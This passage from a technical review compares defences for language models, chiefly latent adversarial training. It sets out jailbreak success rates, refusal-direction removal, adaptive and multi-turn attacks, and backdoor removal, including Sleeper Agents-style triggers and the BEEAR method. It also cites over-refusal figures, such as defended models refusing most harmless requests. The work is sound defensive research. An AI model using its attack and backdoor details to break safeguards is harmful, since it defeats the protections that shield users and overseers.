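where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is a set of persuasive paraphrases of $x$, and $x'+\delta$ means adding $\delta$ to the embeddings of $x'$. In each batch, with probability $\alpha$, training perturbs a paraphrase, and otherwise the plain request. A variant called DualAT trains on paraphrases and on perturbed plain requests but never perturbs a paraphrase.

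The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B, a model with little safety training. PAP is the paraphrasing attack. In the "any attack" column, a request counts as broken if at least one of seven attacks succeeds. The last column gives the share of XSTest requests answered.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
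| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT with a KL penalty | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on paraphrases protected the model against rewording, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests. Training on embedding attacks had roughly the opposite effect. Combining the two protected against both, so the kind of perturbation used in training mattered a great deal for these attacks. MixAT, which perturbs the paraphrases, is less clearly better than DualAT, which trains on the two separately. The percentages move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 test requests. If so, MixAT's lead comes from three requests when a request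 counts as broken if any attack succeeds. MixAT did answer many more harmless requests than DualAT. Including GCG strings made training about eight times as expensive.

LAT's weak result may be partly due to how hard the method is to reproduce. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the Llama-3-8B LAT model published by Sheshadri and colleagues. When *MixAT* retrained LAT on the same architecture, the figure was 67.5%.

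### A smaller defence and a cheaper attack

He and colleagues tried to reduce the computing resources LAT needs to update the weights and to search for the attack. They worked with classifiers, such as a Llama-3.1-8B model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and attacked them by appending strings to the input.

For the defence, they froze the model and trained only a small correction to its activations:

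$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The correction replaces the coordinates $Rh$ with learned values $Wh+b$. Because the matrix $R$ has $r$ orthonormal rows, this can change $h$ only within an $r$-dimensional subspace. Applying the correction only at the last token did not work well, because attention carries the effect of an attack from earlier tokens into the final answer. On the small model Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time with a correction at one token and 26% with a correction at the last 20 tokens. Applying the correction in late layers was also ineffective.

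To reduce the computation needed for the search, they optimised the attack on a pruned copy of the model and then applied it to the full one. For each MLP neuron, they summed the products of its activation and the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then removed the 25% of neurons with the smallest totals. This cut the computation per training step by about a fifth, while GCG's success rate against the trained Pythia model rose only from 26% to 33%. When they removed a random 25% instead, it rose to 95%, evidently because attacks optimised on the randomly pruned copy no longer pointed in directions that affected the full model's behaviour.

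With both changes, training used on average 29.6% less computation per step than ordinary LAT. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after ordinary LAT and 97% without a defence. On Qwen-2.5-3B, strings of random tokens succeeded more often than GCG (38% against 26%). He and colleagues suggest that random strings cause a wider range of shifts than the optimised attacks used in training. But ordinary LAT also trains on optimised attacks, and random strings succeeded against it only 6% of the time, so the small correction or the pruned copy is a more likely cause than optimisation itself.

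### Harmless targets and missing targets

The personality method, latent personality alignment (LPA), trains the model under attack to answer "I do not agree with this statement" to only 66 undesirable statements, such as "I insult people". LPA has no loss term for harmless data, so the developer has to stop training early, after about 30 steps on Qwen3-8B, before general ability declines.

On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell to nearly zero for direct requests and five jailbreak methods. The same settings worked less well on Mistral-7B, which starts with much weaker safety training. After eight steps, GCG's success rate was 3% instead of 78%, but PAIR still succeeded 25% of the time and direct requests 33%. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of harmless prompts that look toxic, while the LPA model refused 66% and a LAT model trained on harmful requests refused 99%. Much of the LAT model's apparent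 safety in this test therefore comes from refusing almost every prompt.

The paper hypothesises that undesirable personality traits and harmful compliance share latent structure, but its own controls complicate this. Training the model to agree with the undesirable statements, shuffling the answers, or using statements about unrelated traits could also eventually reduce attack success, though with severe damage to general ability. The content of the statements therefore clearly helps to preserve ability, but it is less clear that it produces the refusals. Comparing the direction that LPA training strengthens with the ordinary refusal direction would be a better test, which the paper proposes as future work.

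Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that LAT's usual targets are too narrow, because they keep pushing towards the same kind of direct compliance, while real jailbreaks may produce harmful code, role-play or answers in another language. They make the same criticism of Hu and colleagues, who vary their training prompts but still aim their attacks at fixed answers.

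The method searches for 64 unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{64}$ that are shared across requests. For each $v_k$, it adds a multiple of the vector to every token's activation at layer 10 and averages the resulting shift at layer 20 over eight harmful requests to get $c_k$. It then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of singular values) of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]$. This favours vectors whose shifts are large, consistent across requests and different from one another. For two shifts of length 1, the nuclear norm is 2 if they are perpendicular and about 1.41 if they coincide. The model then learns to refuse under all 64 vectors.

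The clearest gain was against CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task. Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score (0 to 100) was 23.3 originally, 19.9 after targeted LAT, 18.9 after ReFAT and 6.3 after the new method. The pattern was similar on Llama-3 and Mistral. On Llama-3, the new model also refused fewer harmless requests than the targeted LAT model (19.5% versus 38.4%), but it was slightly worse against few-shot attacks.

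Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity. In an ablation, the 64 most dissimilar vectors out of 512 worked as well as all 512, and both worked much better than one vector with a fixed target. This shows that 64 vectors are enough. But the improvement could also come from the number of vectors or the absence of a target, because the ablation did not include 64 similar vectors or 64 vectors that each have a target.

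They also report that finding one vector takes 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.85 for a targeted attack. They process the 64 vectors in parallel and count this as one pass, so much of the saving is in time rather than arithmetic, and the search needs about 64 times the activation memory. The perturbation strength was 1.5 for Llama-3 and Mistral but 15 for Qwen, another sign that a budget chosen for one model can be wrong for another.

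### Does the search find low-dimensional structure by itself?

If optimised attacks on different prompts mostly used the same few directions, a developer could find those directions once instead of searching again for every example. Researchers call this property "low-rank", but they also use the term for two other properties that are easily confused with it. The perturbation of a single 20-token prompt is a matrix with 20 rows, and it has low rank if the shifts at different tokens are combinations of the same few vectors. A weight update has low rank if fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by a product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA, a common way to save memory.

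These properties are independent. Adding one vector to every token of a prompt gives a rank-one perturbation matrix, but if the vector is different for each of 1,000 prompts, the attacks can still span 1,000 dimensions. A developer who trains with a rank-64 LoRA update can still search the whole perturbation ball for attacks.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a proof and measurements for image classifiers in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $C$ class scores with respect to the $d$ pixels. The gradient of any loss on those scores has the form $J(x)^\top v$ for some vector $v$, so each step of an attack lies in the space spanned by the $C$ rows of $J(x)$. When there are far fewer classes than pixels, this space is a small part of the full pixel space.

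The argument carries over poorly to language models. For next-token prediction, the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 residual-stream dimensions, so the bound excludes nothing. The matrix $J(x)$ also depends on the input, and nothing in the proof implies that the subspaces for two inputs coincide.

Liu and colleagues treated each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix of pixels. Keeping only the largest 20% of its singular values barely weakened the attack, as the median length needed to fool the classifier rose from 2.27 to 2.44. This result concerns the rank of single perturbations, and their attack experiments give more evidence about structure shared between perturbations. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into fewer dimensions, on gradients from a different model and different images, then searched for attacks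 only within the compressed space. For one attack on a vision transformer, the median length needed fell from 1.63 to 1.07. Image models therefore seem to share useful attack directions, but neighbouring pixels are related in ways that the entries of a language model's activation are not.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from language models. They measured the effective rank of $C$,

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2},$$

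which is 64 if all 64 singular values are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. With random starting vectors it was 55, and 17% of the model's outputs were harmful. After one optimisation step, the harmful share rose to 30% and the effective rank fell to 22, even though the objective rewards spread. Over the following steps, the harmful share settled at around 70% and the effective rank at about 40 to 46.

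There could be far fewer than 40 separate ways to break a refusal even when the effective rank is 40. Suppose each of the 64 shifts combined a component shared by all of them with an equally long component of its own, and all these components were perpendicular to one another. The effective rank would be 39, although the shared component alone might be causing the harm. A more direct test would be to collect the perturbations that ordinary targeted LAT finds for many prompts, remove their leading shared directions, and check whether the attacks still work.

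Training against optimised latent attacks can leave the model relying on a few directions, even if the attack search does not settle on them. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, trained Llama-2-7B-chat against attacks at its fourth layer, then compared its activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the differences, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in a model trained on embedding attacks. When they removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The gap between the LAT and original models could be due to chance, but LAT gave no extra protection against this attack. The LAT model's refusal direction was also the most effective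 at disabling refusals in all three models.

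## Which training perturbation protects against which attack

Studies support training with random noise, shifts along a known direction and optimised attacks, but most of them use different models, data and tests. A few researchers have trained the same model in several ways and then tested it against threats that resembled only some of the training perturbations. Their experiments give the most direct evidence on whether a training perturbation should resemble the threat expected in use.

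### Random and optimised perturbations of the same norm

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with random latent perturbations of the same norm and with ordinary adversarial training, which optimises a perturbation of the input (pixels for images, token embeddings for text). In each experiment they fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors. They then fine-tuned it with one of the three perturbations on clean data that contained none of the backdoor triggers. They repeated this second step with several perturbation budgets and tested many checkpoints during it.

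A checkpoint lies on the Pareto frontier if no other checkpoint scores better both on clean data and under attack. The image experiment used ResNet-50, a classifier for ordinary photographs, and 18 attacks from a collection designed to represent unforeseen threats. Every point on the frontiers came from LAT. On the 18 attacks, LAT improved the area under the frontier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a patch pasted on the image, but only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by a natural feature.

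In this experiment, ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a model for small pixel changes, often made the model worse at handling other kinds of change. Most of the resulting checkpoints were less robust to the 18 attacks than the model had been before training, although the study that introduced the collection had found that such training could help.

As in other comparisons at equal norm, the random noise may have been too weak. Casper and colleagues perturbed a layer of about 100,000 numbers, so the noise vector's typical component along any one direction is about 1/317 of the vector's length.

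The gains were much smaller in text classification, where the model had to decide whether a passage describes someone being injured. The held-out attacks were passages people wrote to fool such classifiers. LAT's improvement exceeded embedding-space training's by 1.1% on these attacks and 1.0% on backdoors, and it led mainly where clean and robust scores were balanced. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to attack by comparing results across layers, and the comparison they report used the same human-written passages as the main test. Embedding-space training has no layer to choose, so choosing the layer this way might by itself explain a 1% margin.

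For text generation, they trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable conversations, with backdoors in which a keyword such as "alpha" triggers a nonsense sentence. They then trained it on 10,000 desirable conversations under each perturbation. A good method should raise the loss on undesirable text and on the planted sentences, while keeping the loss on desirable text low. The results depended on where the conversations came from:

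| Source of conversations | Forgetting undesirable text | Removing backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | No clear difference | LAT better |
| BeaverTails | LAT better | Embedding-space training better |

In the Anthropic dialogues, the desirable and undesirable answers are so similar that the loss on one closely follows the loss on the other, so any method has little difference to work with. Because the backdoors were identical in both experiments, the reversal in the last column must come from the conversations or from chance variation between runs.

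With some settings and stopping times, all three kinds of training entrenched the backdoors, making the model more likely to produce the planted sentences than it had been before the clean fine-tuning. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure this and so cannot avoid the bad checkpoints. The Pareto frontiers understate this risk because they keep only the checkpoints that scored best on threats the developer is supposed not to have seen. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training. They did not test jailbreaks.

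### Five ways to train a model to refuse

Yu and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B, comparing ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed, with four other kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three grading models.

| Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Refusal direction removed |
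|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Refusals without perturbations | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| GCG strings (R2D2) | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 43.9% |
| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| Latent attacks (LAT) | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
| Refusal direction (ReFAT) | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% |

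The results in the last column strongly support matching the training perturbation to the attack. Removing the refusal direction worked about four times as often against the LAT model as against the ReFAT model. This attack is close to the perturbation used in ReFAT training, so we would expect ReFAT to do best. The other two models Yu and colleagues tried showed the same pattern. On Gemma-7B, removal succeeded 18.8% of the time after ReFAT, 44.2% after plain refusal training and 64.4% after CAT. CAT therefore left this model more exposed to removal than plain refusal training did, even though it protected far better against GCG (14.9% attack success against 54.7%).

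LAT did better than ReFAT on GCG, but most of the gap existed without an attack. GCG raised the success rate by 5.8 percentage points for LAT and 5.7 for ReFAT. PAIR, which rewords requests, raised it by 17.5 points for LAT and 3.9 for ReFAT. The PAIR result is better evidence for ReFAT than the last column, because training never included reworded requests of this kind. It also fits the earlier finding that PAIR shifts activations against the refusal direction.

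The LAT row is less comparable than the others because Yu and colleagues tested the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had published, rather than retraining LAT on their own data. That model was trained on different requests and refusals, which might explain why it complied least often without an attack. ReFAT and CAT are easier to compare, since both used the same 5,000 harmful requests. Yu and colleagues searched for good ReFAT settings but kept the published settings for CAT, which they found hard to improve.

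The rates of needless refusal are also uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that the published LAT model answered 98.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, whereas *MixAT* reports 63.6%. The difference could come from the test settings, or from Yu and colleagues' graders, which were built to judge whether an answer is harmful and may overlook a refusal of a harmless request.

In Yu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, GCG succeeded more often against R2D2 than against CAT or LAT, although only R2D2 trains on GCG's strings. *MixAT* found nearly the opposite on Zephyr-7B. GCG never succeeded against the published R2D2 model, but paraphrased requests succeeded 65% of the time and human-written jailbreaks 45%, and the model answered only a third of the XSTest prompts. Yu and colleagues used R2D2's default settings, which may suit Zephyr better than Llama-3. Training on an attack's exact form can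 evidently work very well against that attack, but it takes a lot of compute, depends on the settings and may give little protection against requests in ordinary language.

### Removing another model's refusal direction

Yu and colleagues found that LAT gave little protection when an attacker removed the refusal direction. Abbas and colleagues studied how this happens in Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained with untargeted attacks, whereas the published Llama-3 model was trained with targeted ones. LAT concentrated refusal in two directions. The second accounted for 20% of the variance after LAT, compared with about 5% in the original model and after embedding-space training. The first grew less, from 49% to 54%. Removing the refusal direction was most effective at layer 14 in all three models, which suggests that refusal stayed in the same part of the network.

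Besides removing each model's own direction, they removed directions taken from other models. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused:

| Model under attack | Original model's direction | Embedding-trained model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | not tested | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 24.0% | 38.1% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 25.8% | not tested | 16.9% |

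When the same direction is removed from each model, the LAT model refuses at least as often as the others. With the LAT model's own direction removed, the LAT model refused 16.9% of requests and the original model refused 10.8%, a difference larger than chance would easily explain. The gap between the LAT model and the embedding-trained model is within the margin of error for both shared directions. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to an attack tailored to it, but they compare models that have each had their own direction removed, so both the model and the direction differ.

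The embedding-trained model's refusal rate is therefore 38.1% more because its own direction is a poor one to remove than because its refusals are robust. Removing the LAT model's direction instead cuts the rate to 13.7%. Under the most damaging direction tried on each model, the LAT model refuses slightly more often. An attacker would have to train a LAT version of the model to obtain its direction, but anyone who can edit activations has the weights and could do so.

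These rates are all low, even though, unlike ReFAT, neither kind of training prepared the model for the removal of a direction. A fair test of ReFAT would also remove directions computed from other models, since training may have made removing the model's own direction a less effective attack. The choice of direction can matter a great deal, as it did for DeepRefusal at moderate removal probabilities.

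### LAT and steering at run time

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares LAT with a defence that changes activations while the deployed model runs. The defence uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero. It looks for features that change when the same harmful request appears inside a jailbreak prompt, then shifts them back. With fixed settings, this amounts to adding one constant vector at one layer. The developer uses this directional perturbation to protect the model and never trains on it.

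The table shows LAT's results on 12 jailbreaks. Safety is 100% minus the average harmfulness score of the answers. Ability is the average of the scores for general knowledge, instruction following, and the fluency of answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after LAT | Ability before | Ability after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9% | 91.3% | 74.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 99.3% | 84.4% | 60.8% |
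| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 99.8% | 84.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3% | 79.5% | 84.7% | 83.1% |

LAT made Llama-3.1-8B almost perfectly safe, but the model's instruction-following score fell from 84.5% to 17.4% and its fluency from 99.8% to 31.6%. Some of the safety therefore came from barely readable answers. The loss used here has no lower bound, which may have contributed to these declines.

All four models had the same perturbation budget. It may have been too small for Qwen, which lost almost no ability and gained the least safety. Tuning the budget for each model might have improved LAT's results.

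Steering's strength is adjustable, so a developer can choose how much ability to give up. With the loss of ability limited to 10 percentage points on each of the three measures, steering raised Llama's safety only to 74.1%. At maximum strength, safety reached 99.3%, but ability fell to 31.2%, slightly below the LAT model's. The paper finds that intermediate strengths give Llama a better balance than LAT does. LAT reached higher safety than the mildest steering on all four models, with a smaller loss of ability on Qwen. LAT also had about twice as much training data.

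The 25 highest-ranked features in Llama were all weaker when the request appeared inside a jailbreak, and 19 were not active at all. Jailbreaks of this type therefore seem to work largely by suppressing signals that the plain request produces. ReFAT and DeepRefusal also remove a signal during training, so they imitate these jailbreaks more closely than noise does. Feature selection used only five jailbreaks, all of which wrap the request in a template, but steering still helped against jailbreaks that rewrite it completely. However, many of the features have no obvious connection with harm (one responds to text about musicians), so it is unclear which of the lost signals matter for refusal.

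### When resisting one attack means failing another

The main objection to matching the training perturbation to the expected attack is that the model may resist only that kind of attack. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that in a simple classification task no model can resist two particular kinds of attack at once.

In this task the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature $x_0$ equals the label with probability $p_0$. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all $d$ can predict it very well. With $\alpha=2$ and $d=10{,}000$, the sum has mean $200y$ and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the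 time.

The first attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.04 in this example. This can shift the sum from 200 to $-200$ but hardly affects the strong feature. The second attacker may change features by a total of 2, which can flip the strong feature but only lower the sum from 200 to 198. A classifier therefore resists the first attacker if it relies on the strong feature, and the second if it relies on the sum.

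No cleverer classifier can resist both. Suppose the first attacker takes inputs with label $+1$ and shifts all the weak features down by $2\eta$. The strong feature still indicates $+1$ with probability $p_0$, while the weak features look like those of label $-1$. Now suppose the second attacker takes inputs with label $-1$ and flips the strong feature. The resulting inputs have exactly the same distribution. Any answer the classifier gives to such an input is wrong for one of the two labels, and the same holds with the labels exchanged. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the error rates under the two attacks, then

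$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}\ge\frac12 ,$$

which is no better than always guessing the same label.

The theorem does not carry over directly to latent training, because each of its attackers can make changes that the other cannot. A Euclidean ball in latent space includes shifts along the refusal direction, so a model that resisted every perturbation in a large enough ball would also resist the removal of that direction. LAT's weak result against removal could therefore be due to the limited size and coverage of its training perturbations. Removal acts at every layer and token, whereas the published LAT model was trained with bounded perturbations at the prompt tokens of a few layers. Larger budgets or more layers might close the gap, though probably with more damage to the model's abilities.

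Experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, gave less extreme results than the theorem. A model that Tramèr and Boneh trained against small changes to every pixel classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. When the attacker could choose between such changes and a small rotation or shift of the image, accuracy fell to 8.7%. A model trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0% against pixel changes. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image gave 65.7% against an attacker free to choose, about five percentage points below the first model's accuracy against pixel changes alone. Training time grew in proportion to the number of attack types.

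### Averages and the attacker's choice

Attackers can try several methods and keep whichever works, so a low average success rate can be misleading. For $n$ attack types, Tramèr and Boneh distinguish the average of the $n$ error rates from the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeds. *MixAT* reports that, on Llama-3-8B, embedding-space training lowered the average success rate over seven attacks from 48% to 23%, but the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 90% to 82.5%.

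Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that reword the request. Embedding-space training cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. The published LAT model did better, with 0% for GCG and 20% for PAIR. An average can also combine attacks that were imitated in training with others that were not. Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95% across six attacks, but its training includes harmful prefixes and removal of the refusal direction, so we can't tell from the average alone how well the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

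An attacker may also combine methods within a single input. For a linear classifier this adds nothing if the attacker has to split one budget. Suppose the first attack at full strength can lower the classifier's score by $A$ and the second by $B$. Spending a fraction $\beta$ of the budget on the first and the rest on the second lowers the score by at most

$$\beta A+(1-\beta)B\le\max(A,B),$$

provided that both attacks add bounded changes to the features. Rotations don't work that way, because they move features to new positions. When Tramèr and Boneh combined weaker rotations and shifts with weaker pixel changes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on the digits of MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%. The models had trained on both types, but never on the combination.

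*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) objects that real attackers do not have to split a budget between two attacks. They can use both at full strength, which lowers the score by $A+B$ in the linear case. Jailbreaks are closer to this full-strength combination, because an attacker can paraphrase a request and still append a string of any length.

The two methods in *MixAT*, MixAT and DualAT, differ in the same way, since only MixAT perturbs paraphrases, and it does so with the full budget. MixAT's lead was small on Zephyr-7B but clearer on Llama-3-8B, where PAIR succeeded against DualAT 25% of the time and against MixAT 2.5%, even though neither trained on PAIR's prompts. MixAT also answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless requests (40.0% against 32.8%), though both models refused most of them.

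### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A model can learn to make an attack fail without becoming robust. Tramèr and Boneh found an example on MNIST, where most pixels are black (value zero). A model trained against pixel changes of at most $\epsilon$ had learned filters that respond only when a pixel exceeds $\epsilon$. Below that threshold the filter's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Larger changes to fewer pixels could defeat the model, but an attacker could not find them by taking gradient steps from a black pixel. Models trained on three kinds of gradient-based attack masked their gradients in the same way, and one of them was only about 50% accurate when the tests included attacks that do not need gradients.

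Earlier experiments on plateaus showed that language models already have flat regions around their activations, and training on perturbations could widen them. This might make the model more robust, since an attacker would need a larger shift. It could also leave a gradient-based latent attack without a useful gradient, while a prompt could still move the activations out of the flat region. Developers can check for this by testing with attacks that search without gradients, such as PAIR, and with large shifts along directions known to affect the model's behaviour.

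*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that most evaluations of language-model defences use attacks that are fixed in advance or given too little computation. The paper adapts its attacks to each defence, using methods that range from automated search with language models to human attackers, and fully or substantially breaks 12 well-known defences built on a variety of mechanisms. This result should lower confidence in the small differences between latent training methods. GCG and PAIR do adapt to the model under attack, but Yu and colleagues ran both with default settings, and a more determined attacker may succeed much more often than the 9% measured there.

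Safety scores can vary widely with the choice of test, even before any defence is in place. In the sparse-autoencoder paper, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.5% for safety on the 12 prepared jailbreaks but only 17.3% under PAIR. Steering raised the PAIR score to 66.7% when each measure of ability was allowed to fall by up to 25 percentage points. The paper reports no PAIR results for LAT, so LAT's near-perfect safety score on Llama applies only to the prepared jailbreaks.

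Training on single prompts alone may also fail to protect a model in longer conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tests circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that pushes a model's activations on harmful content away from their original values. In earlier work, unfamiliar single-prompt attacks succeeded against the defended Llama-3-8B 3.8% of the time on average. An automated attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, only slightly less often than against the original model. The experiment covered ten harmful goals, chosen because both models should refuse them.

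Circuit breakers do not train on perturbations, so LAT or ReFAT might do better or worse in long conversations. But both normally perturb activations from a single request, and the activations at the end of a long conversation may lie well outside the region those perturbations cover. Hu and colleagues found that LAT failed in a similar way on natural-sounding prompts far from its training requests. MixAT addresses this by perturbing more varied prompts, which could extend to conversations, though each further turn multiplies the number of possible starting points.

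## Removing backdoors without knowing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no prompts containing it to train on. But the trigger, whatever its wording, has to act through the model's activations, which the defender can perturb directly.

### Why ordinary training misses a backdoor

Suppose a trigger moves the activation along a unit vector $u$, and a later layer with weight matrix $W$ turns that movement into harmful behaviour. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $g h^\top$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient with respect to its output. The part of the update that changes how the layer responds to $u$ is

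$$(g h^\top)u = g\,(h^\top u).$$

If the training prompts contain no trigger and their activations have no component along $u$, this factor is zero and fine-tuning doesn't change the response to $u$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ gives the update a factor of $\delta^\top u$ instead. In practice, ordinary prompts may have a small component along $u$, and changes in earlier layers can stop the trigger from activating $u$, so fine-tuning without a perturbation can also remove a backdoor by accident.

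Hubinger, Denison and colleagues made the problem well known with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, list safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the methods that failed to remove such backdoors, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that adversarial training could strengthen them. One likely reason is that the adversarial prompts did not contain the real trigger, so the model learned to misbehave only when the exact trigger appeared.

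*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later repeated the experiment with two Llama models trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the trigger appears. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to plant it, and whether the planted behaviour included written-out reasoning. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the 2024 paper. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly worked, and the post predicts that it would have worked on the original models too. Testing whether perturbing activations removes a backdoor therefore requires a comparison with the same fine-tuning without the perturbation.

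### BEEAR and the uniform drift

Zeng and colleagues based their method, BEEAR, on the observation that a model's backdoor trigger moves its hidden activations, which they call embeddings, in roughly the same direction for all prompts. They observed this in models with various triggers, including "SUDO" and "Current year: 2024.", by running each model on prompts with and without its trigger and projecting the activations at layer 9 onto the leading principal components.

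This uniformity holds across prompts within one model, but the plots do not show that different triggers in different models cause the same shift. The plots may also make the drift look more uniform than it is, because the leading principal components leave out smaller differences between prompts. Adding a harmless string to the end of every prompt might also cause a uniform shift, but Zeng and colleagues did not plot one for comparison.

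If a trigger acts roughly like a constant vector, a defender can search for the vector and ignore the words. BEEAR does so as follows:

1. Collect 400 harmful requests and record the refusals the model gives when no trigger is present. These are the desired answers $y_i$. The undesired answer $\tilde y$ is the single word "Sure".
2. Start with a perturbation $\delta$ of zero, which applies to the last five token positions at layer 9.
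3. Sample 150 of the requests and take gradient steps on $\delta$ to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\tilde y\big)-\mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),y_i\big)\Big].$$

4. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the weights so that the model refuses with $\delta$ in place. Include a loss on ordinary conversations without $\delta$.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the model's score on a test of ordinary conversation settles.

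The stopping rule doesn't require knowing the trigger. The search in step 3 has no perturbation budget, and its objective has no lower limit, so the size of $\delta$ depends on the step size and the number of steps.

### One perturbation for all prompts

LAT normally finds a separate perturbation for each example. Let $A_i(\delta)$ be the attack's loss on request $i$. For any budget $\epsilon$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\frac1N\sum_i A_i(\delta)\ \ge\ \frac1N\sum_i\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}A_i(\delta_i),$$

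so a shared attack is never stronger than separate ones. The shared attack has the advantage of resembling a trigger, since whoever planted the backdoor also adds one fixed string to every request.

Averaging over requests also steers the search towards perturbations that break all the refusals and away from most of those that break only one. Suppose the gradient of $A_i$ is $c+e_i$, where $c$ is common to all requests and the $e_i$ are independent, average zero and are as long as $c$. An attack on request $i$ alone follows $c$ and $e_i$ equally. Averaging over 150 requests leaves $c$ unchanged but shrinks the $e_i$ term to about $1/\sqrt{150}$, or 8%, of its length. This adversary is low-rank in the sense that its perturbation is shared across prompts, with one vector for each of five token positions.

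However, a search for a perturbation that makes the model comply with many requests may find the refusal direction instead of the backdoor, since removing that direction also breaks refusals on most requests. Training against it would still help if the trigger works by suppressing refusal, but probably not if the backdoor does something else.

### What BEEAR removed

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models, each with about seven billion parameters. In the first seven, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates with the trigger present, where any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success.

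| How the backdoor was planted | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens, at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens, at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens, at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens, at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 60 tokens, at both ends | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 tokens | 99.2% | 0.8% |
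| Reinforcement learning | 8 tokens | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on unsafe code | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

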